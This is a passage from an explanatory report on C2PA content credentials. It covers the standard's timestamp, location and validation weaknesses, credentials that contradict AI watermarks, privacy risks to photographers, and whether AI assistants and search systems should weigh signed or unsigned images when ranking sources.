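C2PA's approach partly explains Adobe's result, because a timestamp can show that a signature was made before the certificate was revoked. Continuing to accept such a signature makes sense when a company is replacing old certificates, but much less sense when it revoked the certificate because the camera could sign images it hadn't taken.

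The timestamp problem arises because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. In breaking news, somebody could pass off an old photograph of another fire as tonight's. The location problem appeared in Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which left location data outside the protected part of the file. When the researchers changed the location in a signed picture, a validator certified under C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false location without a warning. The specification allows such gaps so that people can remove private details later. The researchers propose additional signatures for this instead.

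C2PA does not meet the last three goals in the table and never claimed to. But to use C2PA data as evidence that a source was present, an assistant needs the time and place to be correct and different validators to give the same result.

Credentials can also stop working. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. Under the specification, a trusted timestamp lets validation continue indefinitely, and C2PA says that content signed while an older certificate was valid will always count as valid under the earlier trust rules. Either the Arizona picture lacked something it needed, or the validators didn't apply those rules.

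Searches found no public reply from C2PA, but it seems to have acted on some of the criticism. The researchers say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, and that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

C2PA's conformance programme certifies products. Golaszewski and colleagues say that it sets no security requirements for validators, the programs that check signatures, and relies largely on what companies report about themselves. In the Microsoft report, Young and colleagues say that it now enforces security levels for signing certificates, which concern the devices that make signatures. These claims can both be right because they cover different parts of the system, and an assistant needs both parts to be secure.

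The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, urged organisations to start preparing to use it. These recommendations are compatible, because a newspaper can sign its photographs now while an assistant waits before giving those signatures much weight.

### Credentials that contradict the watermark

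Even with a secure signature, a signer can leave something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested images with watermarks that identify them as AI-generated but credentials that omit this. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI, so the credentials and the watermark can both pass verification while implying different origins.

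They generated 500 images and added a 256-bit watermark. Their detector counted the watermark as present if it read at least 192 bits (75%) correctly. An image without the watermark should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is eight standard deviations above that, so a false alarm is extremely unlikely if the bits behave randomly.

Testing the images with four combinations of watermark and credentials produced 2,000 cases. Another 1,500 came from compressing the images, cropping them or imitating a screenshot, then signing them with credentials that didn't mention AI. A check that compared the credentials with the watermark classified all 3,500 cases correctly.

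This is good evidence that a simple comparison can catch the contradiction, and Nemecek and colleagues know of no deployed system that makes this comparison. The perfect score is weaker evidence about pictures on the open web, because the researchers added the watermarks themselves and knew which detector to use. They cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. They also signed the images with a certificate they made themselves. A validator that required a certificate from the official trust list would have marked the manifests as valid but not trusted, although a trusted signer can leave out the same information.

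A contradiction should make a system cautious, but it doesn't prove that a photograph is fake. An honest photographer might have used an AI tool to reduce noise, or an attacker might have copied a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

### The risk to sources

More detailed credentials are better evidence that someone was present, but they can also identify that person. The human rights group WITNESS examined this in a report on surveillance risks, which it announced in *Trustworthy by Design* in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes one of the report's seven scenarios at length. In it, a documentary filmmaker records managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She doesn't know that her editing software adds her account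 details to every file by default, so her name goes with the clip.

Removing a photographer's name may not be enough to protect them. The WITNESS report notes that times, places and device details from many pictures can reveal a photographer's movements, even if no single picture does. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry credentials, and this would not require a change to the standard.

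*Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the WITNESS research with the security analysis. Even when a device uses a new certificate for each photograph, consistent details such as software versions and the order of edits can be used to link its pictures. Checking a file also creates risks, because a website that validates uploaded files receives the picture and the user's IP address. One tool that ran on the user's device still contacted a server every minute during a session.

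If an assistant checked credentials on its own servers, those services could not identify individual readers, but the assistant's company would have a record of who had asked about what.

Some of this conflict between privacy and evidence may be avoidable. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) discusses ways for a photographer to prove affiliation with a news agency while remaining anonymous even to the agency, so that no court or government could force the agency to name the photographer. That might be enough for an assistant, which needs evidence that a professional was at the scene but doesn't need the photographer's name.

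### Using credentials in ranking

Searches found no search engine or RAG system that uses C2PA credentials to rank its sources. One could exist, since companies disclose little about how they rank sources. Google's search can show some credentials in its "About this image" panel, but this doesn't change the order of the results.

The most promising use may be recognising copies. If pictures on five websites all have manifests that lead back to one photograph from a reporter's camera, a system can count them as one source. This works even when each site has written a different caption, which would make comparing the text unreliable. The manifests don't show where the captions' claims came from.

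Credentials could also raise a source's weight for particular facts. A signed time and place should count as evidence of whether tape blocked Mill Lane at ten past eight, but not of what caused the fire. A verified name could stop a stranger from impersonating the council, but it wouldn't expose an imitation news site such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, which could have signed its stories in its own name.

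Deciding what to do about missing credentials is harder. Suppose half the pictures people post of the fire are genuine, and the rest are old, staged or AI-generated. The figures in the table are invented.

| Adoption | Genuine pictures with credentials | Misleading pictures with credentials | Chance of being genuine, with credentials | Chance of being genuine, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
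| High | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

When few people use credentials, their absence says almost nothing about whether a picture is genuine, so a heavy penalty would be a mistake. With high adoption, a penalty looks justified on average but would be unfair to anyone who can't sign. If a resident's old phone doesn't support C2PA, neither a genuine nor a misleading picture from it will have credentials. The likelihood ratio for their absence is then 1, so the picture's chance of being genuine should stay at 50% instead of falling to 11%. The same applies to any picture that has passed through an app that removes all credentials.

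WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that people shouldn't automatically discredit content without verifiable provenance, since some journalists have no access to the tools and others would be in danger if they used them. World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA data can already count against a file in systems that use such data to judge trust. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* recognises a similar harm in the market for journalism, where price differences could exclude marginalised communities and smaller outlets that lack the tools.

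A penalty would also favour institutions over the people who criticise them. The fire service's press office can buy software that signs its videos, while a resident who filmed the wait for the first engine probably sent the clip through a messaging app. If a user asked whether the response was slow, the system would mark down the resident's clip but not the fire service's video.

Giving signed sources a bonus can have the same effect as penalizing unsigned ones. If the model reads only five pages, every signed page that moves up may push an unsigned one off the list. A system could avoid this by ignoring credentials when it chooses pages, then checking them only when two accounts disagree about when or where someone took a picture.
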